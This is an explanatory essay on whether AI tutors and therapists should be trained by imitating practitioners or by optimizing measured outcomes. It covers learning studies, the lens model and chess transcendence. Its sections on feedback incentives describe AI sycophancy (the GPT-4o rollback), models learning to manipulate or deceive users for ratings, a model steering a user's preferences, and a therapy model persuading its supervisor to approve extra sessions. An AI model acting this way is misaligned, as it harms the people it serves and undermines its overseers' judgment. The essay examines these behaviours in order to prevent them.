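# Imitating Expert Practitioners or Optimizing Outcomes: Two Ways to Train AI for Beneficial Long-Term Influence

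## Two ways to train an AI teacher, coach or therapist

An AI tutor, coach or therapist is a language model that talks with a person to change them for the better, for example by teaching them algebra or making them less anxious. The change takes weeks or months, but the model acts one message at a time. Developers can train the model to copy what skilled human practitioners say at each point in a conversation, or they can measure how people turn out afterwards and train it to do more of whatever came before good results. The choice matters mainly because what pleases people now often doesn't benefit them later.

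Suppose a student stuck on an equation in February asks her tutor for the answer. The tutor instead asks what happens if she subtracts 3 from both sides. She is less pleased that afternoon than if she had been given the answer, but she knows more in June, when she takes an exam without help. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) call this the "natural friction" of expert teaching. They argue that language models start with the opposite tendency because the people who produce the training examples are instructed to make replies complete and conversations short.

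Leaving the friction out can measurably hurt how well people later work on their own. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 raised grades during practice by 48%, but once the researchers took it away, those students scored 17% below students who had never had it. A version with prompts designed to protect learning raised practice grades even more and largely removed the later harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar drop after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. In their second experiment, people who had practised fractions with access to GPT-5 then solved 71% of the test problems alone, compared with 77% for people who had practised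 without it. Among the GPT-5 users, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, but this comparison is weaker evidence because they chose how to use the tool.

Students do not reliably notice which kind of teaching helped them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) randomly assigned physics students to active classes or lectures, and the active group learned more but felt that it had learned less. But in another randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions, possibly because advanced students judge their own learning better. A developer who trains an AI tutor on students' judgments of their own learning does not know in advance whether those students judge it accurately.

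### Copying and scoring

A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each act a in each situation s. For a tutor, the situation is the conversation so far plus whatever the tutor knows about the student, and the act is the next message. Human tutors also have policies in this sense, though nobody has written them down.

A demonstration is a recorded or purpose-written example of what a practitioner says in a given situation. Imitation means training a model to give the practitioner's act a high probability, and the usual technique is supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on example texts. *TACT* (2026), a project on English tutoring, gives a concrete picture. Its developers cut recorded lessons at the teacher's turns. The model receives the tutoring instructions, the learner's profile and the dialogue up to that point, and the teacher's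 actual next message is the target. Training then lowers the quantity

−Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is the conversation up to turn t and aₜ is what the teacher said next. A message to which the model already gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and the less probable the model made it, the more it adds. Nothing in the formula refers to what the student did afterwards, that day or in June. Perczel and colleagues worked this way from a dataset of 100,000 hours of one-on-one tutoring, most of it on projects lasting four to six months.

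Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. If the rating is a measured result in the person the AI is helping, such as an exam score or a symptom scale, the method is outcome optimization. A score on an exam in June is also a delayed outcome, meaning it arrives days to months after the actions that helped cause it.

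Waiting for June is slow, so developers often use a reward model, which is trained to predict a score. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, built a mathematics tutor with both methods in turn. They first fine-tuned it on dialogues in which another AI model had played the tutor. Then they let it teach simulated students while a judge model scored each finished dialogue on eight dimensions, including accuracy, emotional support and not giving away the answer. The tutor's score on that last dimension rose from 41.1 to 76.5, as rated by a separate model. The reward did not measure any human's learning. The judge's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the benefit the developers want.

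OpenAI likewise fine-tunes its models on ideal responses before applying reinforcement learning. The practical question is therefore which method should determine how a model influences people over months.

Outcome optimization can work on real students. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 770 students in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same chatbot. For a random half, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery, simulated many possible sequences of practice problems, and assigned the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted performance. The other half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. In June 2025, the students whose problems the algorithm chose scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. But the algorithm chose only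 the difficulty of the next problem and did not affect what the chatbot said, which is where manipulation would have to happen. It also maximized its own estimate of performance, not scores on the June exam, which the researchers used to test the method.

A practical reason not to train on the exam itself is that it yields one score per student after five months, without showing which of the tutor's many messages contributed to it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between turn-by-turn scores, which are easy to learn from but also easy to game, and delayed outcomes, which reflect learning more closely but are noisy. Of the 88 tutoring studies it coded, 15 trained a policy specifically for tutoring, and 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task.

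### Why feedback gives a model a reason to work on the person

If the reward is the person's own later feedback, a model can earn a high score by doing what the person would rate well, or by changing the person so that the ratings go up. Reinforcement learning does not distinguish between the two. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a system trained to maximize a reward signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal by any means available. Their experiments with simulated users produced models that did so.

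*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is trained with a reward for her future satisfaction. Alice really does end up more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it keeps urging her to eat well, so the highest-scoring policy is to soothe her and support her bad diet.

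The formal version gives the person a cognitive state θ, which covers any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they rate things. The total reward is the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps, so the person rates each act according to their state at that step, and acts can change θ. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one scores −100 because he doesn't yet believe in them. Each later one scores +100 because by then he does. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, and it keeps rising. Training that counts three or more steps therefore favours converting him.

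"Incentive" is used narrowly here to mean that every best-scoring policy changes how the person's evaluations develop, compared with doing nothing. It doesn't imply that the model wants or plans to change them. Training raises the probability of whatever came before reward, which can include influence on the rater.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a harmless case of chasing feedback, in which a chatbot was trained partly on the predicted chance that users would give a "love" reaction. Users tend to give that reaction as they leave, and the most heavily optimized model put "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, sometimes in reply to gibberish. The consequences were worse in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o trained with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered people, validated their doubts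 and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI believes that the added reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", though that is what Alice's assistant maximized.

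The opposite remedy is to shorten the horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set the two objectives side by side. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the act that maximizes

r(now) + γ·r(next step) + γ²·r(the step after) + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Myopic training scores each act by itself, which amounts to setting γ to 0, so that only r(now) is left. They prove that a model trained in this way has no incentive, when it acts, to control any later state or any later reward. Converting Bob now costs 100 points and earns nothing back. An incentive to sway whoever scores the present act does survive, since a single message is enough for flattery. Carroll and colleagues add that a short horizon can also hide harm. A clickbait headline wins the click today and loses the reader's trust later, and under myopic training the loss never enters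 the sum.

Setting γ = 0 also removes the incentive for the tutor's hint. The student's mild annoyance in February counts in full, while the benefit in June gets no weight. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that if a form of influence takes N steps, a model with a horizon shorter than N cannot carry it out during training. Their two examples are manipulating a user's preferences and teaching a user a complex concept. Myopic training cannot distinguish between them unless someone adds foresight back, for instance by having an overseer score each action by how well they expect it to turn out (foresight approval).

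### Beneficial influence and manipulation

People go to a tutor or a therapy chatbot to be influenced, so removing all influence would defeat the purpose. Influence is beneficial when it produces lasting change that leaves the person better off and that they would endorse if they understood how it happened. Manipulation bypasses the person's judgment by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness. For example, a tutor who gives a student a hint still leaves her to do the reasoning. Telling her that only slow students need hints would be manipulative because it exploits her insecurity, even if she then worked harder.

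In a less comfortable hypothetical case, a fitness coach knows that a client's chance of a heart attack in the next ten years is about 5%, but tells him it is 30%. The client takes up running, and a year later he is healthier and glad of it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes exaggerating the disadvantages of a choice in its list of manipulation tactics. The client weighed the risk himself, but he used a number the coach had made up.

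The best defence of the coach comes from a welfarist argument in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, which treats the norm against manipulation as a rule of thumb. The rule can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and sincerely interested in the other person's welfare, and the coach may be both. The endorsement condition counts against him. A man can be glad that he runs and still resent the lie, and once he discovers it he has reason to doubt the coach's true warnings as well. He might also decide that he needed the scare. The change would then count as beneficial, but the means would still be manipulative because the coach deceived him.

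The stricter verdict is safer for an AI coach. The welfarist defence depends on the manipulator knowing the facts and caring about the client, and we cannot assume either of a policy that learned to exaggerate because doing so increased the number of workouts. Counting workouts will not reveal the problem, because the count is the same whether the client exercises out of a true fear or a false one.

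The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so it could cover manipulation that a model learned in training without its developers intending it. The ban probably wouldn't cover an AI coach that exaggerates if the only effect is to make people fitter.

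Carroll and colleagues propose a much more demanding test, "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes only if the person would rate it at least as good as having no AI system, from every cognitive state they could reach. The test rules out converting Bob, because he objects to it now. It can also rule out nearly every other policy, and in some of their examples only doing nothing passes.

### A running example

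The figures in this example are invented. A student is stuck, and her tutor can do one of three things: give a hint, give the answer, or pressure her into saying she has improved ("Most people feel much more confident by now. You do too, don't you?"). The table shows how often human practitioners choose each act and how well it scores on two measures from 0 to 1.

| Act | How often practitioners choose it | Self-reported progress | Unassisted exam |
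|---|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | 70% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Give the answer | 29% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Pressure the student to say she has improved | 1% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Self-reported progress is the student's own statement of how far she has come, not how pleased she was on the afternoon she got stuck. Pressure scores highest on this measure because it directly influences what she says. It teaches her nothing about equations, and it scores the same on the exam as handing over the answer. The practitioners are good, but they give in and supply the answer in more than a quarter of cases and seek a compliment in one case out of a hundred. Imitation uses only the column of practitioners' choices, while outcome optimization ignores that column and trains on whichever of the two scores the developer collects.

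## The argument for imitation, step by step

The case for training an AI tutor or therapist by imitation rests on four premises.

1. Skilled practitioners do people lasting good.
2. Their foresight shows in their single acts, so a model that copies the acts carries the foresight over.
3. The imitation loss contains no term for what the person later does or feels.
4. Training therefore never rewards an act for changing the person.

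If all four hold, developers can have a model that helps people over months without giving it any incentive to manipulate them. The tutor withholds the answer in February to help the student prepare for the exam in June. A model that copies her also withholds it, even though its training uses no exam results.

In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a pure form of imitation, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its appeal is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. Christiano (2016) notes in *How common is imitation?* that much of machine learning already works like this, since translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. He expects such methods to stop working rather than become dangerous.

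### The two objectives

Imitation looks for the policy π that minimizes

L(π) = the average of −log π(a | s) over the practitioner's recorded situations s and acts a.

Outcome optimization looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

the expected sum of rewards over H steps. H is called the horizon, and for a tutor it could be the number of messages in a course. If the June exam is the only thing that counts, every reward except the last is zero.

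The third premise follows from these formulas, because rewards appear in J and not in L. What the student says after a hint does enter L as part of the next situation, so the model learns how a practitioner answers an annoyed student, but it isn't rewarded or penalized for having pleased or annoyed her. The formulas also average over different situations. L uses those that practitioners got into, while J uses those that the model itself brings about.

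In the running example, suppose a model initially chooses each of the three acts a third of the time. The table shows where each kind of training leads if it runs to the end.

| Act | Imitation | Optimizing self-reported progress | Optimizing the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Give the answer | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Pressure the student to say she has improved | 1% | 100% | 0% |

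Imitation raises only the hint. The loss falls from 1.10 to 0.65 (using natural logarithms) and can go no lower, because practitioners themselves vary.

Developers often train a model to imitate first and optimize it afterwards, and the harm can be hidden at first. A model that copies the practitioners averages 0.574 on self-reported progress. Reinforcement learning then makes acts that score above the current average more likely, which initially includes both hints (0.6) and pressure (0.9). If each update changes an act's log-probability in proportion to its score minus the average, hints peak at 76%, by which time pressure has risen from 1% to 6%. Someone who inspected the tutor at that point would mostly notice that it gave more hints.

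### Small errors over a long course

Even a model that departs from good teaching in only one message out of a hundred may be much worse than the teacher it imitates. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed why in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. The 1% rate holds in situations that the teacher got into, but a mistake can lead the model into different ones. Suppose the model approves a student's work without noticing a sign error, and she builds on it for two weeks. A good teacher would probably have caught the error, so the recorded lessons may include no student in her position. The model would then have no demonstration of how to help her and would be likely to go wrong again.

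If each step can cost at most 1, the resulting bound is

the model's total cost ≤ the practitioner's total cost + H²ε,

where ε is the model's error rate in the practitioner's situations. The square comes from a simple worst case, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) spells out. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a model that is lost from then on also loses all the remaining steps. With ε at 1%, a 20-message course contains about 2 bad messages on average and a 40-message course about 7. If mistakes did not spread, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4. The same work proves that no learning algorithm can avoid the squared growth without further assumptions.

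Tutoring may well satisfy one such assumption, that a practitioner could repair the damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) replaces H²ε with uHε, where u is the most harm that a single wrong act can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A teacher can usually sort out a confused student in a lesson or two, which keeps u small. In therapy u can be large, because a client may walk out for good. The better bound also requires the model to have a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and ordinary imitation does not train for that.

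In DAgger, the proposed remedy, the model acts, the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add those examples to the data and train again. For a tutor, teachers would read transcripts of the model's lessons and write the message they would have sent at each turn. This is still imitation, because the training doesn't use any score of how the student did.

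Later work found that plain imitation is less fragile than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that, with the logarithmic loss, the number of recorded courses required for a given accuracy need not grow with the horizon. This holds if the total reward stays within a fixed range, training chooses among a controlled set of policies, and one of those policies is the expert's. Grading a course by a single exam at the end satisfies the first condition, however many messages the course contains. If every step can earn its own full reward, so that the possible total grows with the course, some dependence on length returns. That dependence can even be quadratic again for experts who sometimes vary their choice in the same situation, as human teachers do, unless mistakes are recoverable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot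 and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

The reason is that the sum of −log π over a course equals, apart from terms for the student's replies that the model does not control, minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole course. Fitting the messages therefore fits the distribution of entire courses. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, put the consequence as

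E_π̂[r] ≥ E_π*[r] − D(π̂, π*),

where π* is the expert's policy, π̂ the trained model's, and D the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here r can be any measure of the course between 0 and 1. It could be the June exam, or the student's willingness to take mathematics next year, and nobody has to measure it or even think of it during training.

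This is the best formal support for the claim that foresight carries over, but it comes with conditions that matter for people. D² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of complete courses, so the amount of data has to be counted in students, not messages. The result also depends on the student responding to a given message in the same way whoever sends it, and a teenager who works for a teacher she likes may not work for a chatbot that uses the same words.

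Language models that act over many turns do drift. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared the situations that imitators and experts reached and found that the gap widened as a task went on. Its remedy, which resembles DAgger, has the trained model begin a task and an expert model finish it. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) traced failed runs to an early pivotal mistake and found that guiding the model for a few turns afterwards could often rescue the run. That fits the hopeful case in which u is small. But supervising a model in its own situations did not by itself remove the pivotal mistakes, so the model needed specific training in preventing them and recovering from them. The experts in these experiments were other AI models, and none of the tasks, which included software engineering, required winning back a student's trust.

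### When the model cannot copy the practitioner

The reassuring theorem requires that some policy within the model's reach matches the expert's. *Against mimicry* considers the case where none does. In its example, a person stacking blocks succeeds in about 3 seconds in 95% of attempts, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. Under many natural definitions of the "best" imitation, the robot should therefore fail every time.

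This follows from the logarithmic loss. The developers wanted slow successes, but the demonstrations include none, so giving probability to slow stacking doesn't reduce the loss. The robot can't stack quickly, but it can reduce the loss by moving probability to failure, which improves the fit to the 5% of attempts in which the person failed.

A tutoring model can be in the robot's position if it can learn a teacher's manner but not how she diagnoses mistakes. Suppose each student has one of 20 equally common misconceptions (the figures are again invented). The teacher reads the student's working and, 95% of the time, recognizes the misconception and asks a question aimed at it. The other 5% of the time, she is tired and says "You're nearly there, have another look." The model sees the same working but can't tell the misconceptions apart.

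From the model's position, each of the 20 targeted questions has a 4.75% chance of being the teacher's next message, and the empty encouragement has a 5% chance. A model that tries to match her as often as possible will therefore always give the empty encouragement. A model that minimizes logarithmic loss will instead reproduce her frequencies. It will ask a well-phrased, targeted question in 95% of cases, but about nineteen in twenty of those questions will address a misconception the student doesn't have. A tutor who can't diagnose at a glance should set a short test problem first, but the model doesn't learn to do this because the teacher never needed to.

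Developers usually compute the loss in a way that makes this failure hard to see. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on agents that use websites, notes that every word-piece in a target message carries the same weight, whether it belongs to the decisive action or to filler. In "Good question, let's look at this together. What happens if you subtract 3 from both sides?", the words "subtract 3" express most of the diagnosis. A model can get those words wrong and still have a low loss if it gets nearly everything else right.

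Rohatgi and colleagues make the point formally. They construct cases in which some available model is close to the expert over the whole sequence, but training on the next step picks another model whose squared distance from the expert grows in proportion to the horizon. They also prove that no objective that adds up losses step by step can avoid a factor of that order. Another estimator can avoid it in principle, but it requires too much computation to use in practice. So the two weaknesses reinforce each other, and a tutor that cannot represent the teacher's judgment may also drift further from her as the course gets longer.

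A contributor to the discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* was not persuaded by the objection about the blocks. He conceded that an imitator can fail in this way if it has too few examples or approximates prediction badly, but argued that it will learn as much of what a human does as it can. In his view, complaining that it should simply solve the task amounts to wishing for a more capable safe system. That seems right, but it leaves an empirical question about how much of a practitioner's judgment a given model can learn. The answer may differ between spotting a sign error and noticing that a client has stopped talking about her brother.

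Christiano responds by falling back on maximization. Developers could infer what outcomes the person was aiming for and optimize those, or they could have a rater score how well each act reproduces the intended behaviour and maximize the score. He calls this sensible and the only response that is really understood, but hopes for something that avoids the problems of maximizing. This response seriously weakens the argument for imitation, because the third premise no longer describes the training once a rater scores the tutor's messages.

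### Whether long-term goals come back in

Developers who take the fallback can still keep the training myopic. But a supervisor can't score a tutor's hint sensibly without considering how the student will do in June. Suppose the supervisor in the running example scores each act by the exam result they expect from it. The hint gets 0.7 and the other acts get 0.4, so myopic training ends with 100% hints, as exam optimization did. If the supervisor instead scores acts by the self-reported progress they expect, the training ends with 100% pressure.

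This holds generally. Let M(s, a) be any score that a supervisor gives to act a in situation s. Then the long-horizon reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max_a′ M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and γ the discount factor, makes the same acts optimal. A supervisor who judges by long-term goals has put those goals back into the training. *Non-myopia stories* lists objectives that depend on an estimate of future consequences among six routes by which a system could come to act for the long term after all.

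Forecasting can also expose the supervisor to manipulation. A therapy model might plan to persuade clients that they need another year of sessions. To score its first message, a careful supervisor works out how the next ten sessions would go, including the model's case for the extra year. That case may persuade the supervisor, who then scores the first message highly. Forecasting only in outline reduces this risk, but it also makes the supervisor less able to reward a good plan that depends on details.

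Defenders of myopic training can answer that errors in approval are less dangerous than errors in a reward for outcomes. A teacher who watches the tutor say "Most people feel much more confident by now" can object immediately, regardless of next month's progress score. *Approval directed agents*, also by Christiano, makes the related point that a careless overseer is likely to produce a half-hearted system, whereas a system that pursues a badly specified goal may work against its users. The drawback is that an act must look good to both the model and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits its quality. Farquhar and colleagues have since tested myopic training with foresight approval in experiments.

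But an attentive teacher could also mark down the same sentence under outcome training. Approval has an advantage only if the supervisor disapproves of manipulation even when they expect it to raise the number.

Plain imitation is less vulnerable to this objection because the practitioner never judges the model's act. She produces her own, and the loss measures how much probability the model gave to it. With recorded lessons, she acted before the model existed, so it could not have influenced her. DAgger weakens this slightly, since a teacher who writes the next line has just read the model's side of the conversation and might be swayed by it. Even then, the loss does not reward the earlier message for swaying her. On this narrow reading, the fourth premise holds for imitation but not for foresight approval.

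The model's conduct can still serve long-term aims. A practitioner chooses her words for their later effects, so copying someone who optimizes for the long term can produce the same behaviour as optimizing for it directly. The second premise relies on this. If a therapist's choices serve her client's recovery, a good copy of them will too, and if some of them serve to keep the client paying, the copy will include those as well. But imitation doesn't search for acts that would serve the aim better than hers do, so pressure stays at 1% in the running example however well it would score.

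*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes how a model is trained from how it then reasons, and holds that myopic training does not guarantee myopic thinking. To predict what a far-sighted therapist will say next, a model may have to work out what she is planning. One participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that the data would quickly rule out any hypothesis on which people plan ruthlessly, since the people observed don't. Another called this a very good argument but still feared that a neural network would grasp planning in general before it learned the limits people place on their plans, leaving a dangerous period in between. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects the arguments that imitation learners threaten human extinction.

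The worry is smaller for an AI tutor. The model could learn how teachers plan a student's progress before it learns which methods they refuse to use to achieve it. Examples of teachers rejecting such methods would help, but recordings of ordinary lessons probably contain few, because a good teacher who decides against shaming a student doesn't say so.

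## Whether an imitator can surpass the people it copies

A tutor trained by imitation may be able to teach better than the people in its training data. Psychologists found more than fifty years ago that a model can surpass the people it imitates, and their models were far simpler than today's. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalyzed an experiment in which 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores from a personality test. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic.

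For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores that came as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses in the fitting, so this was imitation, though with only 11 weights to adjust. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses (their "validity"), and the typical model's predictions correlated .31. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, counts 26 of the 29 models as better than the psychologist they copied, while Goldberg's own table shows 25. The models also did better on patients they had not been fitted to. When Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the cases and compared each with its psychologist on the rest, the models did better in 72% of the comparisons.

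Learning from the diagnoses themselves worked much better. A weighted sum fitted to them reached .46, compared with .39 for the best of the 29 psychologists.

### What copying removes and what it keeps

An equation known as the lens model shows where the improvement comes from. Write each diagnosis as the best weighted sum of the scores plus a leftover, and write the psychologist's rating as her own weighted sum plus a leftover. Least-squares fitting makes the leftovers uncorrelated with the scores. The correlation between rating and diagnosis therefore has only two parts, one from the weighted sums and one from the leftovers:

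psychologist's validity = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The model of the psychologist has no leftover, which amounts to setting Rs to 1. The second part disappears and the first becomes

model's validity = G·Re.

The table defines the symbols and lists Goldberg's values for the typical psychologist and for a composite that averages all 29 ratings of each patient.

| Quantity | What it measures | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
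|---|---|---|---|
| Re | How closely the best weighted sum of the scores tracks the diagnoses | .46 | .46 |
| Rs | How closely the psychologist's own weighted sum tracks the ratings | .77 | .89 |
| G | Correlation between those two weighted sums | .68 | .72 |
| C | Correlation between the two leftovers | .08 | .13 |
| Validity of the ratings | Correlation of the ratings with the diagnoses | .28 | .35 |
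| Validity of the model | Correlation of the model's predictions with the diagnoses | .31 | .33 |

For the typical psychologist, .68 × .46 gives the model's .31. Multiplying that by .77 gives .24, and the leftovers add back about .05. The total of .29 differs from the observed .28 because the inputs are rounded averages.

Rs falls short of 1 partly because psychologists get tired or distracted and rate the same profile differently on different days. But they may also use the scores in ways that no weighted sum can express, for instance by treating one high score as alarming only when another is low. The model discards both the noise and any such patterns. This raises the first part of the equation by .072 and removes the .045 that came from the leftovers, so the copy ends up about .03 ahead.

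Copying does not improve G. If the psychologist's weights had been as good as the best ones, G would have been 1 and her model would have reached .46. Her wrong weights kept the model .15 below that, a loss about five times as large as the gain from replacing her with the more consistent model.

Dawes tested whether the psychologists' weights contributed anything. He and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, fixing in advance only whether a high score should count for or against psychosis. These random models had an average validity of .30, nearly as good as the models of the psychologists, and weighting every score equally gave .34. Equal weights also beat the models of the judges in the four other studies he lists. In one, where graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades, validity was .33 for the judges, .50 for their models and .60 for equal weights. In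 tasks like these, the people supplied the knowledge of which factors mattered and in which direction, and nearly all of the copy's advantage came from applying that knowledge consistently.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 72% for models of their judgments. Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios before fitting the models, and 72% of the models outperformed the officers.

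An AI that copies experts' judgments can miss useful information the experts noticed. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the recorded features did predict survival. An imitator trained on the overall ratings would have learned almost nothing about survival, even though the doctors had recorded features that predicted it. A teacher may likewise notice more about a student than her messages reveal.

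Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments raised validity to .35, and a model that copied this average did slightly worse than the average itself. Averaging had already removed most of the individual inconsistency, so the model had little noise left to remove, and it still lost the useful information in the part of the judgments it didn't capture. Neither averaging nor copying removes errors that all the psychologists share.

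In one respect, tutoring is harder to copy than the psychologists' ratings, because a copy's mistakes can build on each other over a course of lessons. The ratings did not affect the patients, so mistakes in copying them could not build up this way.

### Chess players and majority votes

A neural network can represent more than weighted sums, so it need not lose the judgments that depend on combinations of signs. But imitation trains it to match how often people do each thing, and a good match includes their lapses. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that such a copy can't beat the best person it learns from. Suppose that k experts are equally likely to have acted in any given situation and that the data are unlimited. The trained model's probability for each act is then the average of theirs,

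π̂(a | s) = (1/k)·[π₁(a | s) + … + πₖ(a | s)],

and its expected reward is the average of their expected rewards. An average cannot exceed its largest member.

Developers can avoid this by changing, after training, how the model chooses its acts. They lower a setting called the temperature, τ. The usual procedure raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the running example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of hints from 70% to 85% and lowers that of answers from 29% to 15% and that of pressure from 1% to 0.02%. As the temperature approaches 0, the tutor gives a hint every time. It then averages 0.70 on the exam, compared with 0.61 for the practitioners it copied, although its training used no exam scores.

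Zhang and colleagues showed in chess that an imitator can surpass the people it copies. They trained networks to predict the next character in records of Lichess games, excluding players above a certain rating. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to 0, a setting that makes a network almost always choose the likeliest move. This amounts to taking a majority vote among the players. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move a particular player would have made. Imitating a single expert can be enough if her errors are random, because the right act is then still her most frequent one.

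Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, where blunders would presumably have greatly reduced that chance.

A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. These players varied less in their choice of move, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles an erratic 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble an erratic 2000-rated one. They add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

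For a tutor, the vote works only if the most common message is a good one. In the earlier example of the 20 misconceptions, the model's most common message was the empty encouragement, so at a temperature near 0 it would never diagnose a student's misconception. This problem is more likely in conversation than in chess, because teachers can phrase the same good question in many ways, which splits its probability among them, while "You're nearly there" hardly varies.

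### Learning from specialists and combining what they know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call the majority vote "denoising" and describe two other ways an imitator can surpass everyone it learned from. They fine-tuned language models on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world, which let them control what each expert knew. In the denoising experiments, the experts made mistakes independently. A model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to the level of its experts at temperature 1.

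Selection works when people know different things and mostly speak about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that it requires

E[(r_a − r_b)·(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is the reward that an expert earns in a given situation and g is the probability that the data for that situation come from that expert. In words, each expert must tend to appear more often where they are the better of the two. When this held strongly and there were enough experts, the models got nearly every answer right, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

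In tutoring records, the tutors who are best with a certain kind of student are sometimes also the ones who teach those students most often. For example, a school may send students who struggle with basic arithmetic to a specialist, and a model could then learn the specialist's methods for those students and other teachers' methods for the rest. If a platform assigns each student to whichever tutor is free, the model can't use how often a method appears as a sign of the tutor's skill.

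Generalization means combining knowledge from several experts when no single expert had all of it. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required one fact from each of two specialists. A model answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. More varied wording in the training data raised the figure to 37%, and having the model write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60%. A therapy model might combine one practitioner's treatment of insomnia with another's way of talking to teenagers, but these experiments tested only factual recall.

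Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. This is the more serious limit on an AI tutor. A model could produce an explanation that no teacher has used and that works very well, but imitation would not make the model more likely to produce it again.

### When rewards help even with expert data

Training on rewards can also improve on copying without any new experiments. Offline reinforcement learning searches a fixed set of records of actions and the rewards that followed for the best policy those records support. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared it with plain imitation, also called behavioral cloning, in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*

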